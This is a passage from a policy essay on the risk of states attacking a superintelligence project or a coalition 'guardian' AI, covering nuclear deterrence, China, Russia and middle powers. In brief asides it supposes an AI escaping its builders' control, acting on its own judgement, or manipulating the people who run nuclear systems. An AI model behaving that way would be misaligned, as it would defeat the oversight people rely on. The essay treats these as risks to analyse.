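The first and third conditions may both partly hold now. Beijing does not yet seem to take AGI as seriously as Silicon Valley does, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. If a coalition pooled its chips to build a guardian, it would weaken both conditions by drawing attention to the importance of superintelligence and probably widening the gap.

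### Why secure nuclear forces might make an attack unnecessary

James Fearon, whose 1995 theory explains how commitment problems cause war, thinks fears of a decisive advantage are exaggerated. In his chapter for Perry World House, he argues that neither AGI nor superintelligence is likely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that a state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

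Fearon uses the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads and has not been able to make it stop developing its own. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would not change this, because a larger economy does not protect cities from nuclear attack. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. An excluded state fighting for its independence would probably accept more risk than a coalition trying to enforce a mandate.

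The owner of an AGI could escape this situation only with a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts that it could get either, partly because a disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned.

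Suppose that a strike involves 1,000 independent steps and that one failure leaves the enemy with a usable weapon. If each step works 99.9% of the time, the whole strike succeeds only about 37% of the time. For the strike to succeed 90% of the time, each step must work about 99.99% of the time. Real plans would include backups, so the assumption that one failure is enough is too strict, but the example shows how small errors can add up. In the earlier formula for a disarming strike, which sets the harm from retaliation at 100, lowering the chance of success from 90% to 37% raises the prize needed to justify the attack from about 12 to about 175.

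The second obstacle is that nobody can rehearse such a strike against a real enemy, so a planner could not reliably tell whether the steps worked 99.9% or 99.99% of the time. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve the simulations, but its owner could not easily find out whether its forecasts were better or badly misleading. He cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Defenders could make the problem harder by adding decoys.

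Randomisation also limits what a superintelligence could predict. If a general chooses between several plans by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence would lack the information to know the choice in advance. Similarly, a missile that changes course at random is much harder to intercept. Fearon doubts that AGI could provide a perfect missile defence, partly for this reason and partly because such a defence would be a huge system that nobody could fully test.

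Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a state that lost confidence in its missiles could look for ways to deliver nuclear weapons by sea or land. Russia's concern about American missile defences already seems to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. If AI made it possible to track submarines throughout the oceans, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines to large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

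Fearon thinks AGI could still make a first strike more likely to succeed against a state that had not yet adapted its forces, and that the countermeasures could be expensive and dangerous. For example, Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker state losing ground might automate its nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

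Fearon's argument also does not cover states that might attack because they fear losing control of the AI itself. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as agents in their own right. A secure arsenal may deter a rival government, but it gives much less protection against a superintelligence that its builders cannot control. Leaders with this fear could accept everything he says about nuclear weapons and still want to stop the project.

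If he is right that nuclear weapons protect a state from coercion over its vital interests, a guardian coalition cannot safely force a nuclear-armed state to give up its own superintelligence project. The guardian would need that state's consent or a covert way to stop the project. An excluded state that trusted its arsenal to protect it would therefore have little reason to attack the guardian, but it might defy the guardian's mandate.

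### Whether people can judge what a superintelligence could do

Fearon calls much of this debate "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. When someone suggests that AGI could break into a country's nuclear command system, he answers that the country could isolate the system from outside networks. If they then suggest that AGI could brainwash the people who run it, Fearon admits he has no answer, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five biggest problems. If every capability that physics allows is a threat, he says, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research immediately, including one's own.

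Rendall and colleagues reply that people trying to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans could defeat them. A gorilla might correctly conclude that no human could beat it in a fight, but never think of a rifle. They also object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to define.

The comparison is a good reason to be uncertain, but not a reason to think a disarming strike is likely. Of Fearon's arguments, the coin-toss argument holds up best against it, because it depends on missing information rather than a lack of intelligence. But that argument applies only to choices that a defender can keep random and hidden. Even if a submarine commander chooses a course by tossing a coin, a good enough sensor might still find the submarine.

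The argument from untestability is mainly about what would make human leaders confident enough to strike. A superintelligence might calculate the odds of success correctly, but its owners could not check the calculation, and they would be risking their own cities if they trusted it. That should restrain most governments, but not a superintelligence that acted on its own judgement, as Yudkowsky's Sysop would.

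This kind of uncertainty may still be enough to make a state attack. In the calculation above, leaders who put the risk of nuclear retaliation at 10% would attack if they put the danger of waiting at 11%. Fearon would have to convince them that the danger of waiting is well below the risk of retaliation, and it is hard to be that confident about an AI that nobody has built. He is more persuasive about the early stages, when a new AI would still depend on existing sensors, factories and armed forces. An excluded state would probably have some time to adapt its nuclear forces, unless the intelligence explosion also sped up industry.

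### What leaders would believe

Mueller argues that stability depends more on leaders' beliefs about how close AGI is and what it could do than on the facts. He lists four things that AGI's advocates say it could provide: irresistible offensive power, complete protection from attack, explosive economic growth and control over an enemy's politics through manipulation. Fearon thinks that such offensive power and protection are unlikely, that economic growth would not bring control of a nuclear-armed state, and that controlling an enemy's politics through manipulation is fanciful. A leader would have to agree with him about all four to feel safe. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent.

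Mistaken beliefs could also prevent an attack. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. It is hard to imagine a government going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme.

But they think leaders might still take the risk, as American leaders risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. This would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The comparison with Cuba is useful but imperfect, because a government that suspected an intelligence explosion would probably have weaker evidence and less time than American leaders had in 1962. They had photographs of the missiles, and President Kennedy began with a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet Union time to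 withdraw them.

Mueller also doubts that China's leaders would necessarily want to stop American progress. They might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then to copy the result and put it to better use. In that case they would want spies inside the American laboratories and would have no reason to disable those laboratories. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company. Neither idea would be very reassuring if a coalition of governments built a guardian to prevent copies.

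Mueller points out that an attack also requires deterrence to fail. Wars between states have been rare, particularly since 1945, and leaders usually avoid risks they recognize as large. But he blames most major wars on poor decisions by clever leaders with reasonably good information. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought their position was desperate, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

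Better information might calm leaders or alarm them. Sarah Kreps, also writing for Perry World House, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities. She argues that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. This makes sense if states are overestimating each other's progress. If the leader is close to a decisive advantage, however, its rivals would learn from that openness that they had to act soon. Frelinger and Mueller place more of the blame on the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because this expectation drives the race whether or not it is correct.

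### When preventive attack becomes more likely

Burdette and Demelash's RAND study compares these pressures most systematically. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework. The table shows how each variable affects the chance of an attack and how it might apply to a guardian.

| Variable | When an attack is more likely | How it might apply to a guardian |
|---|---|---|
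| Expected shift in power | The shift looks large, fast and lasting | Strong pressure, because the mandate would keep others from catching up |
| Effectiveness of preventive action | Force looks able to prevent the decline | Weaker pressure, because physical attacks on compute would mostly cause delay |
| Cost of preventive action | The attacker expects tolerable losses | Very little pressure for open attack on a nuclear-armed coalition, but more for covert sabotage |
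| Perceived inevitability of conflict | Leaders expect war or extreme demands once the rival is stronger | Depends on whether outsiders trust the coalition |

The first variable depends partly on how fast AI spreads. If economies and armed forces absorb it slowly, as they have most technologies, states that fall behind can expect to catch up. If AI improves itself and quickly changes the military balance, those states may think they have only one chance to act. Clark says much depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning that they expect AGI to transform the world. He sees a dilemma for government advisers, because convincing leaders that AI is extremely powerful could also make them more willing to attack.

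Burdette and Demelash think that leaders might gamble on war, but only if they expected a decisive and irreversible shift that left them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this shift without starting a general war that was just as bad. That second belief is particularly hard to hold when the rival has nuclear weapons. Their finding of a low absolute probability of war is therefore reasonable, even though the stakes could be enormous.

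From their three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One possible reason, besides the greater strength of a state that already has AGI, is that it has seen what the technology can do and knows what it would lose. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to risk war based on a forecast of what AGI will do.

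This finding may give an excluded state another reason to attack first. If the owner of a working AGI is the likelier attacker, a rival with its own project can expect to become a target after the owner succeeds. That reason would be especially strong if the owner were a guardian, because the guardian would already have declared in its mandate that it intended to stop other projects.

Burdette and Demelash later revised the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The first version's summary described the risk of "preventive war", while the revised summary refers to "preventive military action" and "preventive attacks". The main findings did not change, but the new wording makes it clearer that a state could carry out a limited strike without starting a war. The revised summary still says that the probability of war is low, and it applies the comparison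 between preserving and preventing a monopoly to attacks. A low probability of war does not imply an equally low probability of sabotage or a small strike.

### Putting numbers on the danger

Delaney's estimates for MAIM are the most explicit public ones. The table compares them with different figures that one reader offered in the comments.

| Step | Delaney | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| China feels threatened enough | 70% | 90% |
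| China acts | 60% | 95% for low-level sabotage, 20% for direct strikes |
| The United States avoids serious escalation | 60% | 70% |

The two sets of estimates measure slightly different things. Delaney's first step requires China to expect disempowerment, whereas the reader thinks China would sabotage American AI just to keep up. The reader's figures imply a 60% chance of sabotage that the United States tolerates (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7), but only an 18% chance that China feels threatened and launches direct strikes (0.9 × 0.2). So the reader is more confident than Delaney that China would resort to sabotage, but still thinks open attack is unlikely.

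A second reader thought 70% was much too high. In this reader's view, China's leaders are ageing party politicians who would find superintelligence outlandish, and the heads of Chinese technology companies would always assure them that the country was only slightly behind. Delaney also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could fail to attack because American success took it by surprise.

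People also disagree about what superintelligence would achieve. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney estimates that a country that developed it alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10%, because defeating a nuclear arsenal is so difficult. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread gradually, as those of ordinary computers did.

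Delaney himself lists the difficulty of defeating nuclear forces as a reason for doubt, since a mostly successful attempt might still leave dozens of warheads. He also distinguishes being able to defeat China from being able to do so without heavy losses. Even with a decisive advantage, the United States might decide against overthrowing the Chinese government because it would lose too much trade, divert too many resources or put American cities in too much danger.

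These distinctions change the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of success, success has a 50% chance of bringing a decisive advantage, and the owner then has a 50% chance of using that advantage to end the excluded state's independence. By waiting, the excluded state runs a 12.5% risk of losing its independence. That is just enough to justify an attack that is certain to stop the project but carries a 10% chance of nuclear retaliation. If success has only a 10% chance of bringing a decisive advantage, the risk of waiting falls to 2.5% and the attack is no longer justified. The dispute is hard to settle because both sets of numbers are within the range of informed opinion.

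The chance of retaliation also depends on the method of attack. Delaney points out that China apparently cannot fire a long-range missile at the United States that Americans would know was non-nuclear. A conventional strike might therefore look like the start of a nuclear war, which weakens the argument that a rival could safely use conventional missiles, at least in China's case. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. But Americans might then also be quicker to assume that an incoming missile was nuclear.

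### What games can and cannot show

Researchers have also used games to explore how leaders might react. In Intelligence Rising, players represent technology companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say their concern about this has grown. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) is about Breakwater, RAND's own game about the rivalry.

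A game can show that people trying to win can persuade themselves to attack, and which events lead them to do so. It may also expose misunderstandings that a theorist working alone would miss. For example, if players representing China treat a defensive measure as preparation for war, real officials might too.

A wargame cannot show how often a rival would attack in reality. Players know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and they make decisions in hours that a government might debate for months. The designers also have to decide how powerful the AI is and how much each side knows about it. If they tell players that the leading side is about to deploy a transformative AI, the players already know what real leaders would find hardest to believe. An attack in the game is therefore evidence about what leaders might do once they were convinced, but very weak evidence about whether they would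 be convinced.

Formal models have a similar weakness, because the modeler has to choose the payoffs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of mathematical games to find the most likely actions and payoffs for players in a race to AGI. When Root adds dangers that threaten everyone, such as misuse or an AI that escapes control, the players may have reason to cooperate. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, fear of these dangers could also lead a state to attack, so its effect depends on whether leaders think they can make an agreement that the other side will keep.

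## How the incentive differs for the United States, China, Russia and smaller states

Governments that feared the same AI project could still decide differently about attacking it, because they differ in what they stand to lose, what they could hit, how badly the victim could hurt them in return and what they could do instead. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Would-be attacker | Reason to attack | Ability to attack | Exposure to retaliation | Main alternatives |
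|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, if China pulled ahead | Loss of a lead it holds today | Strongest | Nuclear | Export controls, theft of the technology |
| China | Potentially very strong, but only if its leaders expect a sudden shift in power | Good in the western Pacific, weak against the American mainland | Nuclear, plus the loss of imported chips | Copying the leader, building in secret |
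| Russia | Mostly fear for its nuclear deterrent | Covert sabotage | Nuclear, but with little AI to lose | Relying on its arsenal, siding with China |
| Middle powers without nuclear weapons | Loss of independence | Very weak, though some control vital suppliers | Severe | Bargaining for a share, submission |

### The United States

American companies lead in AI, so the United States would be shut out only if someone else pulled ahead. In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, former Obama administration national security official Jacob Stokes considers what the United States should do if China did. He divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it.

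The risk of preventive attack by a state that has fallen behind is highest in the second phase, because its rival's success looks likely but it can still interfere. In the third phase, the owner of the AGI also has a motive to attack. RAND found that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. Stokes warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders can't see it. A government that had planned carefully for the second phase might then not notice when it began.

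Stokes recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI, set up diplomatic channels with China and run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. His summary list of recommendations does not mention military strikes, but elsewhere he writes that conventional weapons could destroy data centres. He wants the government to consider whether measures ranging from diplomacy to physical attack are feasible, including a strike before China had AGI. He also writes that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. According to the Taiwanese outlet i-Media, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), he accepts that it could draw them into a general war. At an online event a week after publication, he said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to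 justify such extreme steps.

Some coverage misreported Stokes's argument as a call to bomb China. The German technology site WinFuture wrote in the headline of *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) that the United States "should" bomb China's AGI data centres. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), repeated the error. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) was more accurate but wrongly said that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable. Stokes makes no judgement about whether AGI will emerge. He asks what would follow if it were imminent or already existed.

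Wilkins also quotes a less-noticed passage in which Stokes suggests that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Such sabotage is more likely than bombing, and Stokes's reasoning would apply equally to China if the United States were ahead.

A government can study an attack without recommending it. The Joint Chiefs planned an air attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963, and in 1964 President Johnson decided against attacking. But this distinction may not reassure Beijing, which cannot know whether a future president would carry out a finished plan.

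The Chinese news site Guancha repeated an American arms analyst's description of strikes on Chinese data centers as extremely reckless in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026). It added that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that discussing the idea so openly was itself harmful. A Shanghai outlet interviewed a local AI researcher in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributed the talk of attack to American anxiety.

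Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, was much more aggressive, though he stressed that he was writing as a private citizen. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), he argued that China should treat an American attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by hitting US bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States itself. He proposed putting conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles for this purpose. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, a total the Pentagon expects it to pass by 2030.

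Hu says he wants to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear. But if Delaney is right that Americans could not tell a conventional Chinese long-range missile from a nuclear one, the limited reply Hu describes could start the nuclear war that both sides wanted to avoid. Hu does not speak for the government, but his article is a fair warning that an American attack meant to be limited might not look limited in China.

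The United States also has better alternatives to attack than anyone else, most importantly its control over exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told Congress that these controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but are unlikely to halt it, and have pushed China to build its own chip industry. Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90% before 2023. Export controls therefore delay Chinese AI, as an attack would, but with far less risk of war. A physical attack would probably cause a delay of only one to five years, so it would add little while the controls still work.

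They would not help much if China made a sudden breakthrough, which Stokes thinks could come from its strength in robotics. In that case, he suggests, the United States could instead reverse engineer or steal the technology. But according to Guancha, he admits that for decades American intelligence has not been organized to steal technical secrets. In a crisis, this weakness could leave a president with fewer choices between accepting a Chinese AGI and attacking it.

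### China

If an American or American-led project were close to success, China would be the excluded state with the most to lose. It would have a strong reason to attack only if its leaders believed that AGI would bring a sudden and decisive shift in power.

Chan says that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and public services, rather than aim for AGI, and that they prioritize cheap models and robots. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, likewise describes a strategy of open development and rapid deployment. An article on China-US Focus notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

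Other researchers read the same policies differently. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces an interest in general-purpose intelligence to the government's 2017 AI plan, and argues that Beijing also sees AGI as a source of international power. Chang, Weber and Chou (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, find that China supports AI for robots and drones partly as a path to AGI. If they are right, the focus on robots is not evidence that China lacks interest in AGI.

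Stokes concludes that China's approach is a messy mixture that is still developing, which seems the safest reading. Judging by spending, any race seems lopsided. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while as of April four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chinese companies have less capital and cannot buy the best chips, so their low spending is weak evidence of what they or their government want.

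Whether China wants AGI matters less to the risk of attack than whether its leaders fear that an American laboratory would one day put them at the mercy of the United States. A government that wants AGI would have no reason for that fear if it expected the technology to spread gradually through factories and offices, as others have. The Chinese documents that mention general intelligence give little evidence of whether China's leaders have this fear.

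China can also follow fast. Its companies can learn from published research, and its spies can try to steal what American laboratories don't publish. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Chan, Anthropic has attributed large-scale distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar ones. He thinks distillation gives only limited help and that Chinese laboratories also make their own innovations. He adds that more efficient models, smuggled chips and access to computing abroad have probably helped them stay close behind the American leaders too.

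A state that gets much of its progress by copying has a reason to leave the original project alone. But distillation works only if outsiders can use the leader's best models. If American companies kept those models for internal use, as some of their staff have proposed, Chinese developers could copy them only through espionage. A guardian would probably be even harder to copy, because its builders would never sell it and its mandate would be to stop others from building one.

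Even if China copied American AI perfectly, the United States would still have more computing power. CSIS estimated that the United States would have about 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, with the American chips also being better on average. If AI systems did the research, the United States could run at least three times as many copies of the same AI researcher. Following fast is therefore a good strategy for China while progress depends on ideas that leak, but a poor one once progress depends mostly on compute. China's incentive to attack could then rise sharply, even if its leaders' opinion of AGI had not changed.

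A third option is to catch up in secret. In the same CSIS paper, Barath Harithas, reasoning as a Chinese planner might, argues that a weaker power should hide its weaknesses so that its rival cannot exploit them, and its strengths so that the rival does not attack too soon. China could hide the electricity use of large computing clusters within that of heavy industry, and announce targets modest enough not to alarm anyone. For example, China set a goal of 300 exaflops (a measure of computing speed) for its national computing network by 2025, when five American companies already had about 30 times as much. Harithas suggests the low target may have been a feint. He expects the United States to discover major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen.

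If Harithas is right, an American preventive attack would often come too late. If the final stage took only three months, as in Bostrom's example, a secret Chinese project could finish months before anyone in Washington heard about it. But Harithas is working out what a sensible planner would do, and he does not show that China is doing it. Chinese companies currently release many of their best models for anyone to download, with detailed technical reports, which makes the country's progress hard to hide. American analysts might notice if the releases stopped, but they could not tell whether a breakthrough or a commercial decision was behind it.

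Concealment is also risky for China. American officials who know that their information may be a year out of date could start to treat every large industrial site as a possible AI project. That would make them more likely to act on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro think this is how states end up attacking rivals that are not arming.

China is much less able to attack American AI than the United States is to attack Chinese AI. It would have to destroy more sites, most of them across an ocean, with armed forces built mainly to fight near China. It also still relies on imported and smuggled chips from the same supply chain as American ones, so an attack on that supply chain would slow its own projects too. The United States would probably retaliate against Chinese data centres, which could leave China further behind. Chinese sabotage is therefore much more plausible than Chinese bombing.

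### Russia

Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals but no AI company near the frontier. Most writers on AI and war mention Russia only in passing, so its likely behaviour has to be inferred from this position.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two advantages that a state with superior AI might gain. One is subnuclear dominance, in which it could win any contest short of nuclear war. The other is a strategic monopoly, in which even nuclear weapons would not protect its rivals. Under subnuclear dominance, Russia would lose much of its influence abroad and find conventional wars harder to win, but it would keep its independence. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and a former White House official both agree with Fearon that a secure second-strike capability would prevent a strategic monopoly. A Russian government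 that shared this view would be foolish to risk its survival by attacking.

If Russian leaders instead expected a strategic monopoly, their motive would be as strong as China's. It might even be more urgent, since Russia's claim to be a great power depends more on its nuclear weapons. A new American model that did AI research unaided might alarm Beijing, but sensors that could track Russia's submarines and mobile missiles would probably alarm Moscow more.

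Russia's most believable threat is to answer an attempt at coercion with nuclear weapons. Many governments would doubt a threat to use them merely because a data centre was running, since the reply could destroy Russia. Covert sabotage is more believable, and Russia would have little to fear from sabotage of its own AI in return, because it has hardly any. The mutual vulnerability on which MAIM relies would therefore not restrain Russia, and a state trying to deter Russian sabotage would have to threaten something else that Russia valued.

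Delaying a decisive AI project is worth less to Russia than to China. China might use the time to finish its own project, which Russia probably could not do. Part of the benefit would also go to China, which might become the next state Russia has to worry about. Russia might therefore prefer to let China take the risk of attacking.

A guardian with a narrow mandate would also take less from Russia than from China, since a ban on building superintelligence matters little to a country that was not going to build one. Russia would object to the surveillance and enforcement powers that came with the ban, because these could endanger its nuclear forces.

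### Middle powers without nuclear weapons

Smaller countries would have the least to gain from an attack, even though they could lose their independence. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, into a hierarchy. This would be a smaller change for a country that already depends on the United States for its defence than for China or Russia, but that country would still lose the ability to change sides or say no.

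Amadori and colleagues, in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, describe what superpowers and middle powers could do if nobody agreed to limit AI. They assume that access to AI will do far more than anything else to determine which states prevail. In their model, the superpowers race until one of them wins, the AI escapes control, or a laggard attacks and starts a major war. An attack is likely if the leader's progress is predictable or highly visible, because laggards can then see that waiting will weaken their position. Middle powers have little chance of winning the race and, acting alone, can do little to make the superpowers stop.

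One option left to smaller states is to join a superpower and hope that it wins, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the patron develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. If each of these were 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three would be about 34%. Even if all three happened, the vassal would have no protection against its patron, which could violate its sovereignty at will.

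This bleak picture assumes that AI outweighs everything else. Stokes's view that AGI would not automatically bring dominance is a good reason to doubt that assumption. If AGI's owner still needed foreign factories, ports and customers, its allies would keep some bargaining power. But Amadori and colleagues point out that slower progress is also dangerous for middle powers. These states would lose diplomatic leverage, for example, if companies based in the superpowers came to run large parts of their economies.

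For now, a few middle powers could delay an AI project without a missile strike, by restricting exports. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and companies in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the chips and memory. A ban on chip exports could have an effect similar to the earlier example, in which a 90% cut in new supply left a country with 120 units of compute after a year instead of 300. A ban on exporting the machines would work more slowly, because factories could keep using the ones they had.

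Supply-chain leverage has limits, though. A supplier that cut off exports would lose its largest customers, and possibly the military protection of the country it was trying to slow. China responded to American export controls with a national effort to make everything itself, and a superpower cut off by its own allies would probably do the same. Like a physical attack on chip production, a threat to cut off supplies is also most useful early, when governments have the least evidence of danger.

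Bargaining for inclusion may be a more promising use of this leverage. An essay from Forethought argues that the United States needs allies such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European countries to beat China, because it is unclear which superpower would get superintelligence first or come out ahead in the industrial growth that followed. According to the essay, these allies should offer their help in exchange for a share of the benefits. Without such a deal, superintelligence might leave the United States producing about 99% of the world's output.

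The weakness of this plan is that the allies would help before superintelligence existed but collect most of their reward afterwards, when the United States no longer needed them. This is the usual commitment problem, with an ally in place of the declining state. Chatham House advises countries that align with an AI superpower to put the terms in writing and keep a way out, and calls alignment a bet on the superpower's continued willingness to provide access. That advice is sensible for ordinary commercial AI, but a written agreement would offer much less protection against a state with a decisive advantage.

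Middle powers have some reason to fear a decisive project but almost no reason to attack it. If they failed to win a share, most would probably submit, and a few might try to use their suppliers to slow the project.

### When the builder is a coalition

A coalition would change these calculations even if it had the same technology as a single country. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) urges democracies to build AI infrastructure together while they have a chance to pull ahead. A guardian coalition would probably need a similar arrangement, with data centres and suppliers in several countries, although the paper does not propose a guardian.

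Spreading data centres among the members reduces what an attacker can gain by hitting any one country. Suppose a coalition has 100 units of compute, divided equally among four countries, and expects the total to triple in a year. If an attacker destroys everything in one country, the coalition will have 275 units at the end of the year instead of 300, which puts it about one month behind. In the earlier table, even a full year's delay was worth less than the attack cost.

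If one member supplied nearly all the coalition's chips, losing its factories could put the project about ten months behind after a year, and further behind after that. Such a country might have no nuclear weapons and be much closer to the attacker than the United States is, so the coalition's safety would be limited by that of its most exposed essential member.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as a way to impose costs on their rivals. Iran has already done this by attacking Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain when it could not easily reach the American mainland. Hu also lists American data centres in the Asia-Pacific among his first targets. An excluded state may not need to attack if it can threaten a small host country into asking the coalition to move its data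 centres.

How well the coalition could prevent this depends on whether its members would fight for one another. If three members had nuclear weapons and each had an independent 1% chance of answering an attack with them, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 3%. In the earlier table, an attacker seeking a five-year delay could accept a risk of at most 2%, so three nuclear powers could deter an attack that one could not. But real allies would consult before acting, and the cautious ones might restrain the others. An attacker might also doubt that any of them would risk its own cities over damage to a factory in a small member state. NATO faces the same doubt, and its treaty lets each member decide what help to give.

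The coalition could also reduce the number of states with a reason to attack, because a country with a real share in the guardian would lose if it were destroyed. This matters most for the middle powers that own vital suppliers, since they might cut off the coalition's supplies if they were left out. Membership would give them a reason to protect the coalition, though they could still threaten to leave if the larger members ignored them.

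For China, the effect could easily go the other way. The coalition would contain many of its best customers and the companies that make the chips and machines it still imports, so China would lose far more trade by attacking it than by attacking the United States alone. But if those companies stopped selling to China when their governments joined, China would lose much of its ability to follow fast, which is one of its main reasons to be patient. The coalition might also pull further ahead by pooling its members' chips. China would then have fewer alternatives to an attack that would hurt it more, and its leaders' choice would depend even more on what they thought the guardian would do to them.

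Russia would gain opportunities to attack, since European members might host data centres within easy reach of its forces and spies. But it would be attacking countries with a direct stake in the project and, in the case of Britain or France, their own nuclear weapons. Its best option might be to persuade one nervous member to withdraw.

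## What the builders could do to make attack less attractive

A coalition building a guardian could try to dissuade the excluded states from attacking. In his chapter for Perry World House, Karl Mueller groups the options into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack less likely to succeed, "threaten and respond" worsens the consequences for the attacker, and "reassure and reward" makes leaving the project alone more attractive.

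Each approach changes a different number in the earlier calculation. As before, q is the chance that the project will end the excluded state's independence if it waits, and r is the chance of nuclear retaliation. Either disaster costs the state 50, and an attack that brings no nuclear response costs 0.5. If s is the chance that the attack stops the project for good, attacking is worthwhile when

50sq > 50r + 0.5(1 − r)

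The table starts with leaders who are certain an attack would work and who put the chance of nuclear retaliation at 10% and the danger of waiting at 20%.

| What the builder achieves | Danger above which attack is worthwhile | Danger the leaders see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 20% | Attack |
| Protection halves the attack's chance of success | 22% | 20% | No attack |
| Nuclear retaliation becomes twice as likely | 21% | 20% | No attack |
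| Reassurance halves the danger | 11% | 10% | No attack |

### Protection

A builder can intercept attacks, hide or disguise its sites, harden them, and spread the work so that no single loss would end the project. Hardening requires different measures to protect data centres from missiles, software from hackers, and engineers from assassination or bribery. Unlike threats and promises, these defences are already in place when the attacker decides whether to strike, so they do not depend on what the builder does later.

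Their main drawback is that the builder must spend money and time on them even if nobody attacks, and a coalition that badly wants to finish first will resent the delay. Mueller expects private companies to resist too, unless someone convinces them of the need. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) is more optimistic and treats resilience as a core part of a competitive national strategy.

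Partial protection may achieve little, since an attacker can look for whatever the builder left exposed. Protection also deters poorly when attackers have little to lose by trying. If a state would lose only 0.01 by launching a cyberattack and ran no risk of nuclear retaliation, the attack would be worth trying with a 1% chance of success, as long as leaders put the danger of waiting above 2%.

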